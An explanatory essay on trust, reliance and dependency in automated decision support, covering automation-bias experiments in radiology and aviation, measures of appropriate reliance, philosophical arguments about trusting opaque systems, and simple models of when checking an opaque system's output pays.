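# Trust and dependency in automated decision support, and how opacity affects them

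## What trust, reliance and dependency mean

Automated decision support is software that gives advice, an alert or a score to a person who formally makes the decision. A loan officer sees a credit score, a pilot sees a warning, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and each can, at least on paper, decide otherwise. Engineers and psychologists have asked since the 1970s why people act on such outputs or ignore them. As the systems have grown more complex, there is also concern that users who cannot see how an output was produced may keep acting on it whether or not the system is reliable. In short, the claim is that opacity turns trust into dependency. Authors use "opacity", "trust" and "dependency" in several senses, and whether the claim holds depends partly on which senses they mean.

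The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score on which low numbers stand for benign findings and high numbers for suspected cancer. The screen already showed a suggested category, presented as coming from an AI product. The suggestion was right on all of the first 10 mammograms, to make the system credible, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers simulated the AI, so the numbers measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine and do not carry over directly to a hospital with a real tool.

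These percentages measure reliance, which means acting on a system's output, whatever the attitude behind it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. A radiologist might accept a wrong category because she thinks highly of the product, doubts her own judgement, or has forty scans waiting, and the behaviour looks the same in each case.

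### Trust as an attitude

Trust, in the sense most useful here, is one of the possible reasons for relying. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. A radiologist who knew for certain which suggestions were right would have no occasion for trust, and neither would one with nothing at stake. (Some philosophers ask for more, for instance that the trusted party be capable of betrayal.)

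Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but leave it off because engaging it takes too long. The other much-cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), places trust at the intention stage, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) connects the two definitions with the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual road. In its model, people weigh how trustworthy the system seems against how risky it seems to do without it. A driver who judges the system accurately can therefore still follow a bad route because she underestimates her own sense of direction, and correcting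 her view of the system would not help.

When researchers use "trust" to mean both an attitude and a behaviour, their results cannot be compared. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments on whether explanations raise trust. One team counted how often people followed the machine, called this "trust", and found that explanations raised it. The other measured trust with a questionnaire and found no effect.

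People's self-reported reliance on an AI system is related, but only loosely, to their tendency to follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was .425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some people also rely on a system that they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that users may have to use a system they think little of, and Benk and colleagues discuss this as "reliance without trust". A log of these users' decisions would suggest that they trusted the system, even if they reported distrust in a questionnaire.

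### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three grounds for trusting a machine. *Performance* is what the system does, now and in the past, including how often its classifications were right. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the case. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. A radiologist might know that a product matched the biopsy results in 94% of last year's cases (performance), that it compares the two breasts for asymmetry (process), or that the manufacturer built it for screening patients without implants (purpose).

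People also use one ground for trust to infer another, such as inferring a sound method from a good record, or expecting a good record from a method they understand. Trust tends to be stable when these inferences agree with what people observe. Lee and See report that trust can be quite volatile when it rests on a single ground.

Users cannot see an opaque system's process, but they may still know its performance and purpose. This weakens the simplest claim about opacity, that users who cannot see inside a system have no basis for trusting it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance mainly when automation is too complex for a complete understanding to be practical, so on their account people normally trust machines that are somewhat opaque to them. Opacity may still leave performance as the only basis for trust, and performance is a good basis only for users who find out how the outputs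 turned out.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do and changes when the evidence about the system changes. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two requirements. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust differs between better and worse systems. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether a person's trust depends on the particular function and moment or applies to the system as a whole. A radiologist with high specificity might trust the software on calcifications, doubt it on dense tissue, and doubt it more after a change of scanner.

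Poor calibration leads to two kinds of bad use, which Parasuraman and Riley gave their standard names, misuse and disuse, in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation more than one should. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Researchers on AI advice usually speak of overreliance, accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting advice that is right. Habitual underreliance, in which a person discounts a system's advice more than its record warrants, is called algorithm aversion. Five radiology societies list it beside the opposite tendency in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

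### Errors that come with the aid

The opposite tendency, automation bias, is to use automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A radiologist makes a commission error if she adopts the software's wrong category although the image contradicts it, and an omission error if she overlooks a tumour because the software failed to mark it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, tested students on simulated flight tasks. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong action for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although they knew that their gauges were always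 accurate and that the aid was not. They still did better over all 100 events, with an average of 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students.

After the session, the aided students estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%. They relied on it too heavily even though they underestimated its reliability. This result is hard to explain if people follow wrong advice simply because they think too highly of the machine. The evidence is limited, however, because the students gave their estimates at the end, when some may have noticed the failures, and because an estimate of reliability is a belief and not quite an attitude.

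Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how someone decides. A questionnaire meant to predict complacency does so poorly. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See cautiously suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

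### Sources of opacity

Opacity is a user's inability to see or understand how a system produced an output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, traces it to three sources. A company or a state may keep its method secret. The user may lack the technical training to follow a public method. Or the method may rely on machine-learning algorithms, which work at a scale and in a way that people cannot follow step by step.

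Different sources of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy but doesn't help a radiologist who cannot read code. Training helps her understand a simple scoring rule, but it helps much less with a large neural network, which even its engineers may not be able to follow. Opacity also depends on the person, so the same product can be clear to its developer and opaque to everyone in the hospital. An experiment that removes one kind of opacity therefore tests the claim only for that kind.

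A system can be opaque while its outputs remain easy to check. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could learn nothing about the supposed algorithm, but they could verify its output because they had the mammogram and the training to read it. Verification here means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the system. The radiologists could not have done this if the software had given the probability that a healthy woman would develop cancer within five years, because no image settles that and the outcome would only be known later.

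### Dependency

As a working definition, dependency is reliance that does not respond to evidence about the system, because the user cannot assess the system or has no workable alternative. One user cannot tell good outputs from bad and does not learn how they turned out, so she has no evidence to respond to. Another knows the system has become worse and trusts it less, but keeps using it because the hospital has no other way to get through the day's scans. Better information would help only the first user.

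Dependency in this sense differs from overreliance, because a person who depends on a system that never errs never accepts wrong advice. Her dependency becomes a problem when the system changes, and until then people may not notice the difference between her and a colleague whose trust is calibrated.

Other authors use "dependence" more loosely, and in human-factors research it is often a neutral term for any use of automation. A 2017 paper by Chancey and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, has "trust and dependence" in its title where others would write "trust and reliance". Lee and See write that trust matters only where one party depends on another to perform some function. Neither usage implies that the user is unable to manage without the automation. In this literature, a finding that "dependence rose" may mean only that people used the aid more.

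### Why acceptance rates are not enough

The easiest thing to count is how often users accept a system's answers, but this count cannot separate trust from dependency. In an invented example, a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. User A accepts 88 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, while user B accepts 81 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Both accept 90 answers, which matches the system's accuracy, so both could look well calibrated to someone who saw only the totals. But only A distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because B accepts 90% of each, as someone choosing at random would.

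On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, so A ends with 96 right answers and B with 82. B would have scored 90 by accepting every output. Blanket acceptance can therefore be the best policy available to a user who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, as long as the system stays accurate.

It also means that B's figures do not yet prove dependency. If an update lowers the system's accuracy to 60% and B, on hearing of it, accepts its outputs less often, then B's reliance responds to evidence about the system, even though B still cannot judge individual outputs. Finding dependency requires a second observation, made after the system or the evidence about it has changed. If lack of an alternative is the suspected cause, it also requires knowing what B could have done instead.

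For discrimination within a batch of cases, researchers speak of appropriate reliance: accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), give this as the common definition and remark that the literature has not defined the term well. The most useful measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They require the user to answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are these:

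- Relative AI reliance = initial errors that the user corrects after right advice ÷ all initial errors that meet right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = initially right answers that the user keeps against wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that meet wrong advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Someone who always follows the system scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

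Applying them to A and B also requires their first answers. Suppose that each first answers 78 of the 100 questions correctly, and is wrong on 20 of the 90 that the system gets right and right on 8 of the 10 that it gets wrong. Suppose also that neither abandons an answer that the system agrees with.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted, of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Changes of answer, of 28 initial disagreements | 18 | 18 |
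| Right answers in the end | 96 | 82 |
| Relative AI reliance | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 11 of 20 (0.55) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 8 (1.00) | 1 of 8 (0.125) |

The first two rows correspond to common measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Neither distinguishes the two users. The switch fraction leaves out cases where user and system agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system in those cases, but it still counts good and bad changes of mind together.

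Two numbers are needed because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people given feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than people given no explanation. They had become more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A single score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

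These measures have their own drawbacks. When a system is accurate, relative self-reliance is calculated from few cases, eight in the example. To get a stable figure, an experimenter has to use a system that makes more errors than a hospital would tolerate, and people may treat such a system differently. The two-answer procedure also makes users think before they see the advice, which many users at work do not do. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a stepwise procedure of this kind, and 20 tested novices.

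If a study does not record people's answers before they see the AI's suggestion, it can score only whether their final answers match that suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. In a single case, this rule cannot distinguish a trainee who copied the error from one who would have made it unaided. Comparing readings with and without the AI can still show the AI's effect on average. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but 7 of 30 when the AI gave a false alarm. The difference is a fair estimate of the false alarm's effect.

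### The claim in three parts

None of these measures can test the claim that opacity turns trust into dependency, because it combines three claims that could each be true without the others.

*Opacity removes grounds for judging the system.* If this is right, users who can see how the system produces its outputs should be better at telling right advice from wrong than users who cannot, and both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures should rise. The claim is weakest where users can check each output against independent evidence or soon learn whether it was right, because they can then judge the system without seeing how it works.

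Opacity may discourage users from checking the evidence they have. For example, a radiologist who is able to read a mammogram may stop looking at it closely. An experimenter can test this by varying what people see of the system and recording whether, and for how long, they consult the underlying evidence. Opacity could also have the opposite effect, since a closed system may make a careful user suspicious and an explanation may reassure her. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, and people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These correlations don't show which came first.

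*Opacity helps make a system hard to give up.* This dependency often involves a whole organisation and develops over years. Staff who do not know how a system reaches its outputs may be unable to specify a replacement, compare a rival product or do the work by hand, and their own skill may fade. An hour-long laboratory session cannot show this, so researchers need to study what people did when a system failed or when someone proposed to withdraw it. Dependency is also harder to attribute to opacity than trust or reliance is, because people come to depend on transparent tools too if the tools are useful enough. Comparing two equally useful systems, one open and one closed, would settle whether opacity contributes.

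## Philosophical arguments about trusting what cannot be inspected

Philosophers mostly approach the claim about opacity by asking when it is reasonable to rely on a source that one cannot check. Their arguments can establish whether a radiologist has good reason to follow a system she does not understand, but not how many radiologists do so. The debate began with trust between people, and the argument closest to the claim about opacity uses terms from that earlier discussion.

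### Trust between people

Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is the usual starting point. On her account, trust is reliance on another person's "good will toward one", not just on their dependable habits. People can betray those who trust them, but can only disappoint those who merely rely on them. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates the difference with a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month. He relies on her to leave again next Monday, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her, and if she stays at home she has not betrayed him. A patient who has seen the same doctor for 15 years also relies on the doctor, but counts on the doctor to want to help him as well.

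Hatherley argues that nobody can trust software in this sense, because software has no motives and nobody can sensibly blame it for a wrong diagnosis. Philosophers call such demanding accounts of trust "thick". Lee and See's definition is thin by comparison, since it allows the trusted agent to be a machine. A philosopher who writes that no one can trust an AI system and a psychologist who writes that users trust one too much may therefore differ only in what they mean by "trust".

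Hatherley thinks the difference between trust and reliance will matter to patients. A doctor who uses a thermometer still makes the diagnosis, so her patients still place their trust in her. But if a system outperformed doctors, Hatherley argues, they would have a duty to defer to it, and patients would then rely on something that cannot care about them. This does not quite follow, because patients could still trust their doctors to choose the system well and to notice when it does not suit a particular case, though doctors can do that only if they know something about the system.

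John Hardwig brought trust into the philosophy of science in the 1980s. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes his argument and later additions to it. Teams produce many scientific results that no single member could vouch for. For example, a statistician cannot redo a biochemist's assays, and the biochemist cannot check the statistics. Either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it with trust in the others replacing some of her own evidence. Hardwig concluded that the trustworthiness of colleagues is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

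Scientists need thick trust in a colleague, since she could invent data or steal an idea. They also have to trust that she makes acceptable value judgments, such as how many false alarms to allow for each missed case. They have grounds for this trust because they train each other, review each other's papers and document their work so that someone could check it later, but a journal's readers still have to trust its reviewers.

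### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen asks what happens to this picture when one of the contributors is an AI system. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they lack the expertise to check. Their dependence is opaque.
2. Opaque dependence is acceptable when they have good grounds for trusting the colleagues, who can answer for what they do.
3. Opaque dependence on an instrument is acceptable on similar terms, if someone trustworthy understands the instrument and answers for it.
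4. Nobody fully understands how certain AI systems reach their results, and the systems cannot answer for themselves.
5. Scientists who use these systems therefore depend on them opaquely without having anyone to trust, and their reliance is blind.

The steps about colleagues reflect a view common among philosophers of science, which Koskinen finds convincing. She had to reconstruct the step about instruments because these philosophers have written little about instruments. Just as people who cross a bridge trust the engineers rather than the steel, a biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works trusts its designers, whose knowledge makes up for her ignorance.

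For the step of her argument about AI, Koskinen draws on Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in the 2000s. A process is opaque to a person if she does not know everything relevant about it, though often she could learn. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know everything that affects its result. Humphreys thought that simulations were already essentially opaque, because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow. Koskinen extends this to many machine-learning systems, which are black boxes even to their developers. Trade secrets don't matter to her argument, since someone inside the company may still understand a secret method.

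One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the system as a single knower. Andy Clark argues that people do not monitor their own memory, so it would be unfair to demand that they monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking. Koskinen replies that a memory or a hunch does not count as justification in science either. A chemist may get an idea in any way, but she has to defend it with evidence that others can examine. A claim that comes straight from an opaque system may have no such evidence. Koskinen accepts that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests hypotheses and scientists then test them by other means, a point she credits to Eamon Duede.

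Given this concession, the argument does not apply when decision support software marks a spot on a mammogram and the radiologist finds the tumour there herself, because she then has evidence that any colleague could examine. It applies to outputs that she cannot check in this way, such as a score that predicts cancer within five years.

Blind reliance in Koskinen's sense also differs from dependency, because a laboratory can rely on a classifier that nobody there understands and still respond to evidence by dropping it when it fails a test. Koskinen calls such systems highly useful and does not tell scientists to give them up. She concludes that philosophers have no account of knowledge that fits both the use of these systems and the role of trust in science.

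### Relying on a good record

Durán and Formanek (2018), whose position Koskinen discusses at length, argue that scientists may rely on an opaque computation without seeing its steps if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They call this computational reliabilism, after Alvin Goldman's theory that reliable processes produce justified beliefs. The evidence can come from tests of the program against its specification and against the world, checks that the results survive small changes in the assumptions, the history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

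Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but she objects that Durán and Formanek do not separate trust from reliance and that they leave out responsibility. Her objection shows that the two theories conflict, but not which one is wrong. They may also be easier to reconcile than she allows, because somebody has to choose the test cases, report the failures honestly and decide how many errors are tolerable, and colleagues can trust that person in Baier's full sense. That person would answer for the system's record, though not for its inner workings.

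A record of good performance is a limited guarantee because it covers only conditions like those of the tests. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues (2018) designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers reported a toaster, regardless of the lighting or what else was in the picture. It is not entirely clear why this works. Anyone would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but a less absurd mistake might go unnoticed. Because Brown and colleagues built the patch to deceive classifiers, the experiment does not show how often they fail in ordinary use, but it does show that a system can pass many tests and still have a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

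By contrast, von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, holds that trust requires transparency. He also thinks that attempts to open the black box have so far done little for most observers, and recommends making the people and institutions around the system more trustworthy instead. In practice this is close to relying on honest testers, a policy Durán and Formanek could accept.

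### Ropes and dogs

C. Thi Nguyen (2022) disputes that only agents can be trusted. He describes one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can also hold toward things. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she puts her weight on it without wondering whether it will hold. Koskinen grants that this attitude may be real but thinks that having it does not give the climber good reason to hang from the rope. In Koskinen's view, a responsible scientist should not stop questioning an instrument without good reason to rely on it.

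Nguyen's account brings trust close to dependency, since a person who has stopped asking questions will miss much of what she would have learned by asking. Trust differs from dependency in what would make her start asking again. A climber who inspects her rope every season and throws it away after a bad fall does not question it while she is climbing, yet over the years her reliance follows the evidence. If she could not tell a frayed rope from a sound one, the same attitude during a climb would be part of a dependency. Opacity matters for this kind of trust when it hides signs, such as fraying, that would make a person start asking questions again.

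Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance where full understanding is impractical, which implies that trust presupposes some opacity. Hardwig would say the same about trust between colleagues. The general claim that opacity destroys trust is therefore wrong, on either a thick or a thin account of trust. This objection does not refute Koskinen's narrower claim, which concerns systems that no one understands. An operator who cannot understand her equipment may still know of an engineer who does, but there is no such engineer for the systems Koskinen describes.

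Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust is possible even with this degree of opacity. He writes mainly about military systems. Soldiers have long worked with dogs, which are opaque and sometimes disobedient, but training makes them reliable enough for dangerous work. A dog handler knows from long acquaintance when her dog is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI should likewise see themselves as handlers. They would take part in the system's training, learn what data went into it, try to trick or break it, and help technicians find the cause when it fails. They would also be responsible for what it does, as a dog handler is responsible for her dog once she has taken off its muzzle.

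Wood adds that "trust" covers several qualities, citing Malle and Ullman's finding that people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Tests could show that an opaque weapon system is capable and reliable, and Wood thinks people might reasonably call it ethical if it always held back when civilians were at risk. He doubts only that a machine could be sincere.

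This directly challenges Koskinen, because the handler is accountable but does not understand the mechanism. Whether the challenge succeeds depends on how well familiarity lets a handler predict failures, and Wood's evidence on this is mixed. He observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but this may be overtrust. He concedes in a footnote that owners do not always predict behaviour as well as psychologists do, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Familiarity can also produce attachment. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

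He acknowledges other limits of the analogy. A fault in networked software can appear in many machines at once, and a machine may fail because someone has poisoned its data, a threat dog handlers don't learn to watch for. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, which has no equivalent with dogs. And a handler sees within seconds whether her dog has obeyed, while a doctor who uses a five-year risk score may retire before she learns how far to trust it.

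Wood's proposal also makes secrecy a problem again. A hospital that buys a finished product and cannot find out what data the developer used has no handlers in his sense. He compares this to buying a trained dog and expecting it to listen to a stranger.

### When to defer and when to distrust

Even if a user is justified in relying on a system in general, she still has to decide what to do when it contradicts her. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies for such cases. Under preemption, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the expert's verdict replaces the user's reasons. Under the total evidence view, the verdict is one reason among others, though possibly a strong one.

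The argument for preemption rests on the system's track record. If a system is right more often than its user, she risks lowering her accuracy whenever she mixes her own opinion with its answer. This happened to the invented user B, who would have done better by accepting every answer, but not to user A, who was mostly right when she overrode the system. Weighing one's own reasons against the system's answer helps only someone who can tell which answers to doubt.

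Lange nevertheless rejects preemption, and he thinks that opacity makes it more dangerous with machines than with people. A user who cannot see what the system considered may assume that it has already taken her own evidence into account. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, and Lange believes that AI systems give no such signs. That is too sweeping, since some systems report how confident they are, but a confident system can still be wrong. He recommends that users defer to a system of proven superiority by default, and withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

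- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Someone who followed these rules would not be dependent, however opaque the system, because her reliance would respond to evidence. She would need little information about the system's inner workings to follow them. She could learn the validated domain and the known errors from a published account of the tests. If she has felt a lump in a patient's breast, she could check a list of the system's inputs to see whether it could have taken the lump into account. Lange expects few current systems to meet his standard, but he says that narrowly focused medical imaging tools come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

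Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, ask what entitles a person to distrust a system. Distrust has to rest on something the person does trust. A diagnostician may trust her experience of a disease, and a computer scientist may recognise a suspicious artefact in an image without knowing any medicine. Someone who has seen a system discriminate may distrust it without any technical knowledge. People can therefore have some grounds for judging an opaque system, but a beginner has fewer, because she has no experience to compare with its output.

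Inspecting a system would not always remove distrust of it. Paaßen and colleagues imagine an insurance company that sets customers' premiums using a score that estimates their risk of future illness. A customer can reasonably distrust the score even if independent agencies have certified it, because the company gains from high estimates. Her doubt is about the system's purpose, so seeing how it works might not resolve it.

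Distrust does not always end reliance, either. Paaßen and colleagues note that workplace rules or an application for welfare may force people to follow results they distrust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers on tools that predict reoffending. Many did not think the tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. They might well keep relying on the tools after further bad news about them, for reasons other than opacity.

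### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues focus mainly on operators who follow a system when available evidence contradicts it. In *weak* automation bias, the operator does not consult the contrary evidence. In *strong* automation bias, she considers it and follows the system anyway. Suppose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. A radiologist who sends the patient home without looking at the scan shows the weak form. Another radiologist looks at the scan, sees the nodule's irregular edges, knows the patient has smoked for years and judges that the nodule needs follow-up. She shows the strong form if she then sends him home because she assumes the software is more accurate.

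In their view, the weak form is negligence, because the operator could have known better and her role required her to. They limit the charge to evidence that someone with her training could recognise as contradictory and could reach without unreasonable effort, so an operator with an impossible workload is not biased. The system's opacity does not excuse a negligent operator, because the evidence she neglected lies outside the system.

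Jovchevski and colleagues also point out that a user who follows a wrong output when no contrary evidence is available has not shown automation bias. If so, a person who depends completely on a system because she cannot check it may be blameless. Any fault would then lie with whoever gave her the system without a means of checking it.

Strong automation bias is a form of deference, and Jovchevski and colleagues raise two objections to it, one of which concerns autonomy. A radiologist who judges that a nodule needs follow-up but defers to the system and discharges the patient acts against her own belief. Deferring once may be reasonable if she is unsure of herself. But if the system keeps making errors and her trust never falls, there is reason to doubt that she can still revise her beliefs about it, a pattern very close to dependency.

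The other objection concerns duty. Hospitals and armies keep a person in certain decisions so that someone weighs the reasons in each case. An operator who says that the evidence pointed the other way but the system is usually right has cited only the system's reliability and given no reason specific to the case. Jovchevski and colleagues find an error made this way more troubling than the same error by a fully automatic system, because the person was there to prevent it.

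Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) as evidence that strong automation bias exists. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as bias, about 7% of the 560 estimates. Yet the experts may have reasoned in the same way in all 67 cases, without knowing which changes would be improvements. If so, it is hard to see why deferring to the AI would breach a duty only in the cases where it led to an error.

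A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is better evidence that people follow advice against their own judgement. Players first assessed whether a partner would cooperate. Of those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended cooperating. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

In another example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. A scoring system rates her as high risk. He knows that its data contain too few gig workers, but he defers to it because it has generally worked well for him. His mistake is not apparent only in hindsight, because he ignored a limit he knew about. If the vendor had kept the data secret, he would not have had this reason to doubt the rating, and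 the same decision might have been reasonable. Opacity can thus reduce an operator's responsibility by hiding limits that he would be culpable for ignoring.

The duty to judge conflicts with the argument from track record. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task they cannot verify in reasonable time, if at all. The hard case is a task that the operator can verify but does less well than the system. A defender of preemption would point to the patients harmed when she overrides the system, while Jovchevski and colleagues would object that if she defers, nobody has really made the decision.

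### The premises that decide the dispute

Koskinen's argument depends most on the premise that somebody must fully understand a system before anyone can take responsibility for it. Requiring full understanding is probably too strict. Humphreys's definition of essential opacity covers both a neural network that nobody can interpret and a weather simulation whose equations every meteorologist knows, because no one can follow all the steps of either. Meteorologists still take responsibility for their forecasts, because they can say what the model leaves out, where it has gone wrong before and when not to use it. Developers who could say as much about a neural network could take responsibility for it in much the same way. If they could say only that it has not failed yet, Koskinen's objection would stand.

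Durán and Formanek's argument depends on a different premise, that a system's track record will hold in the next case, and Wood's depends on handlers being able to sense when it will not. Both premises are factual claims about particular systems and workplaces. They are plausible when a tool is stable, people use it under the conditions in which it was tested, and they soon discover its errors, but doubtful when the vendor keeps changing the tool or a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in the tests. Opacity does the most harm in the doubtful cases, because understanding how a system works is one of the few ways to foresee a failure that has not happened before.

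Users who can check each output against independent evidence can justify their decisions without understanding the software or trusting its maker. A radiologist, for example, can check the output against the scan. But this helps only if she looks at the scan, and no philosophical argument can establish whether people look less carefully when the system is opaque.

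## Models of how opacity changes a user's reliance

Formal models can show when it would be reasonable for users to check an opaque system's outputs less carefully. Opacity could change reliance by making checks not worth the effort, hiding signs that an output is wrong, slowing users' learning about the system and, less directly, weakening their ability to work without it. The round numbers in the derivations are illustrative.

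### When checking pays

A user who receives advice can accept it as it stands or check it first. Checking pays when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss that the user avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of the check in the same units as L.

Suppose two systems each give wrong advice in 5% of cases. One is legible, meaning the user can follow how it reached an output, so checks are quick and effective. The other is opaque, so checks take longer and find fewer errors.

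| | Legible system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice is wrong (q) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a check reveals the error (d) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loss avoided (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of a check (c) | 2 | 5 |
| Expected benefit of a check (q × d × L) | 4 | 1 |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 2.5% | 25% |

The user should check the legible system and accept the opaque one unchecked. Without checks, her average loss is 5 units per case with either system. Checking reduces this to 3 for the legible system (2 from the effort and 1 from the errors she still misses) but would raise it to 9 for the opaque one. She does not overestimate either system, yet the opaque one could become five times worse before she had reason to start checking it. She is not dependent in the strict sense, because her reliance responds to evidence, but it would do so very late.

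This result assumes that opacity changes d and c, which is plausible for a five-year risk score but not for a mammogram, where both depend mostly on the image and the radiologist's training. The inequality also assumes that the user knows q. If she wrongly believed that the legible system erred in only 2% of cases, she would stop checking it too, and an observer could not tell her mistake from a sensible response to opacity.

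If the mechanism is real, people should check more when errors have worse consequences or when checking takes less effort. Experiments on verification effort can test this. The mechanism would be doubtful if people checked opaque and transparent systems equally often, even though checking the opaque ones took more effort and found fewer errors.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a more general version in which the worker can also do the task by hand. She either does everything herself, delegates everything without checking, or delegates everything and checks it. A small change in her ability to check can switch her abruptly from manual work to full delegation. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to her than failure, so her extra accuracy is worth 1.4 units. If she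 is poor at checking, she delegates the task as soon as the effort of doing it herself exceeds 1.4 units. Success is worth 26 units more than failure to her employer, who therefore loses 2.6 units per delegated task and bears only 30% of the effort she saves. This apparent misuse of automation comes from a conflict of interest, since the worker has no bias or false beliefs.

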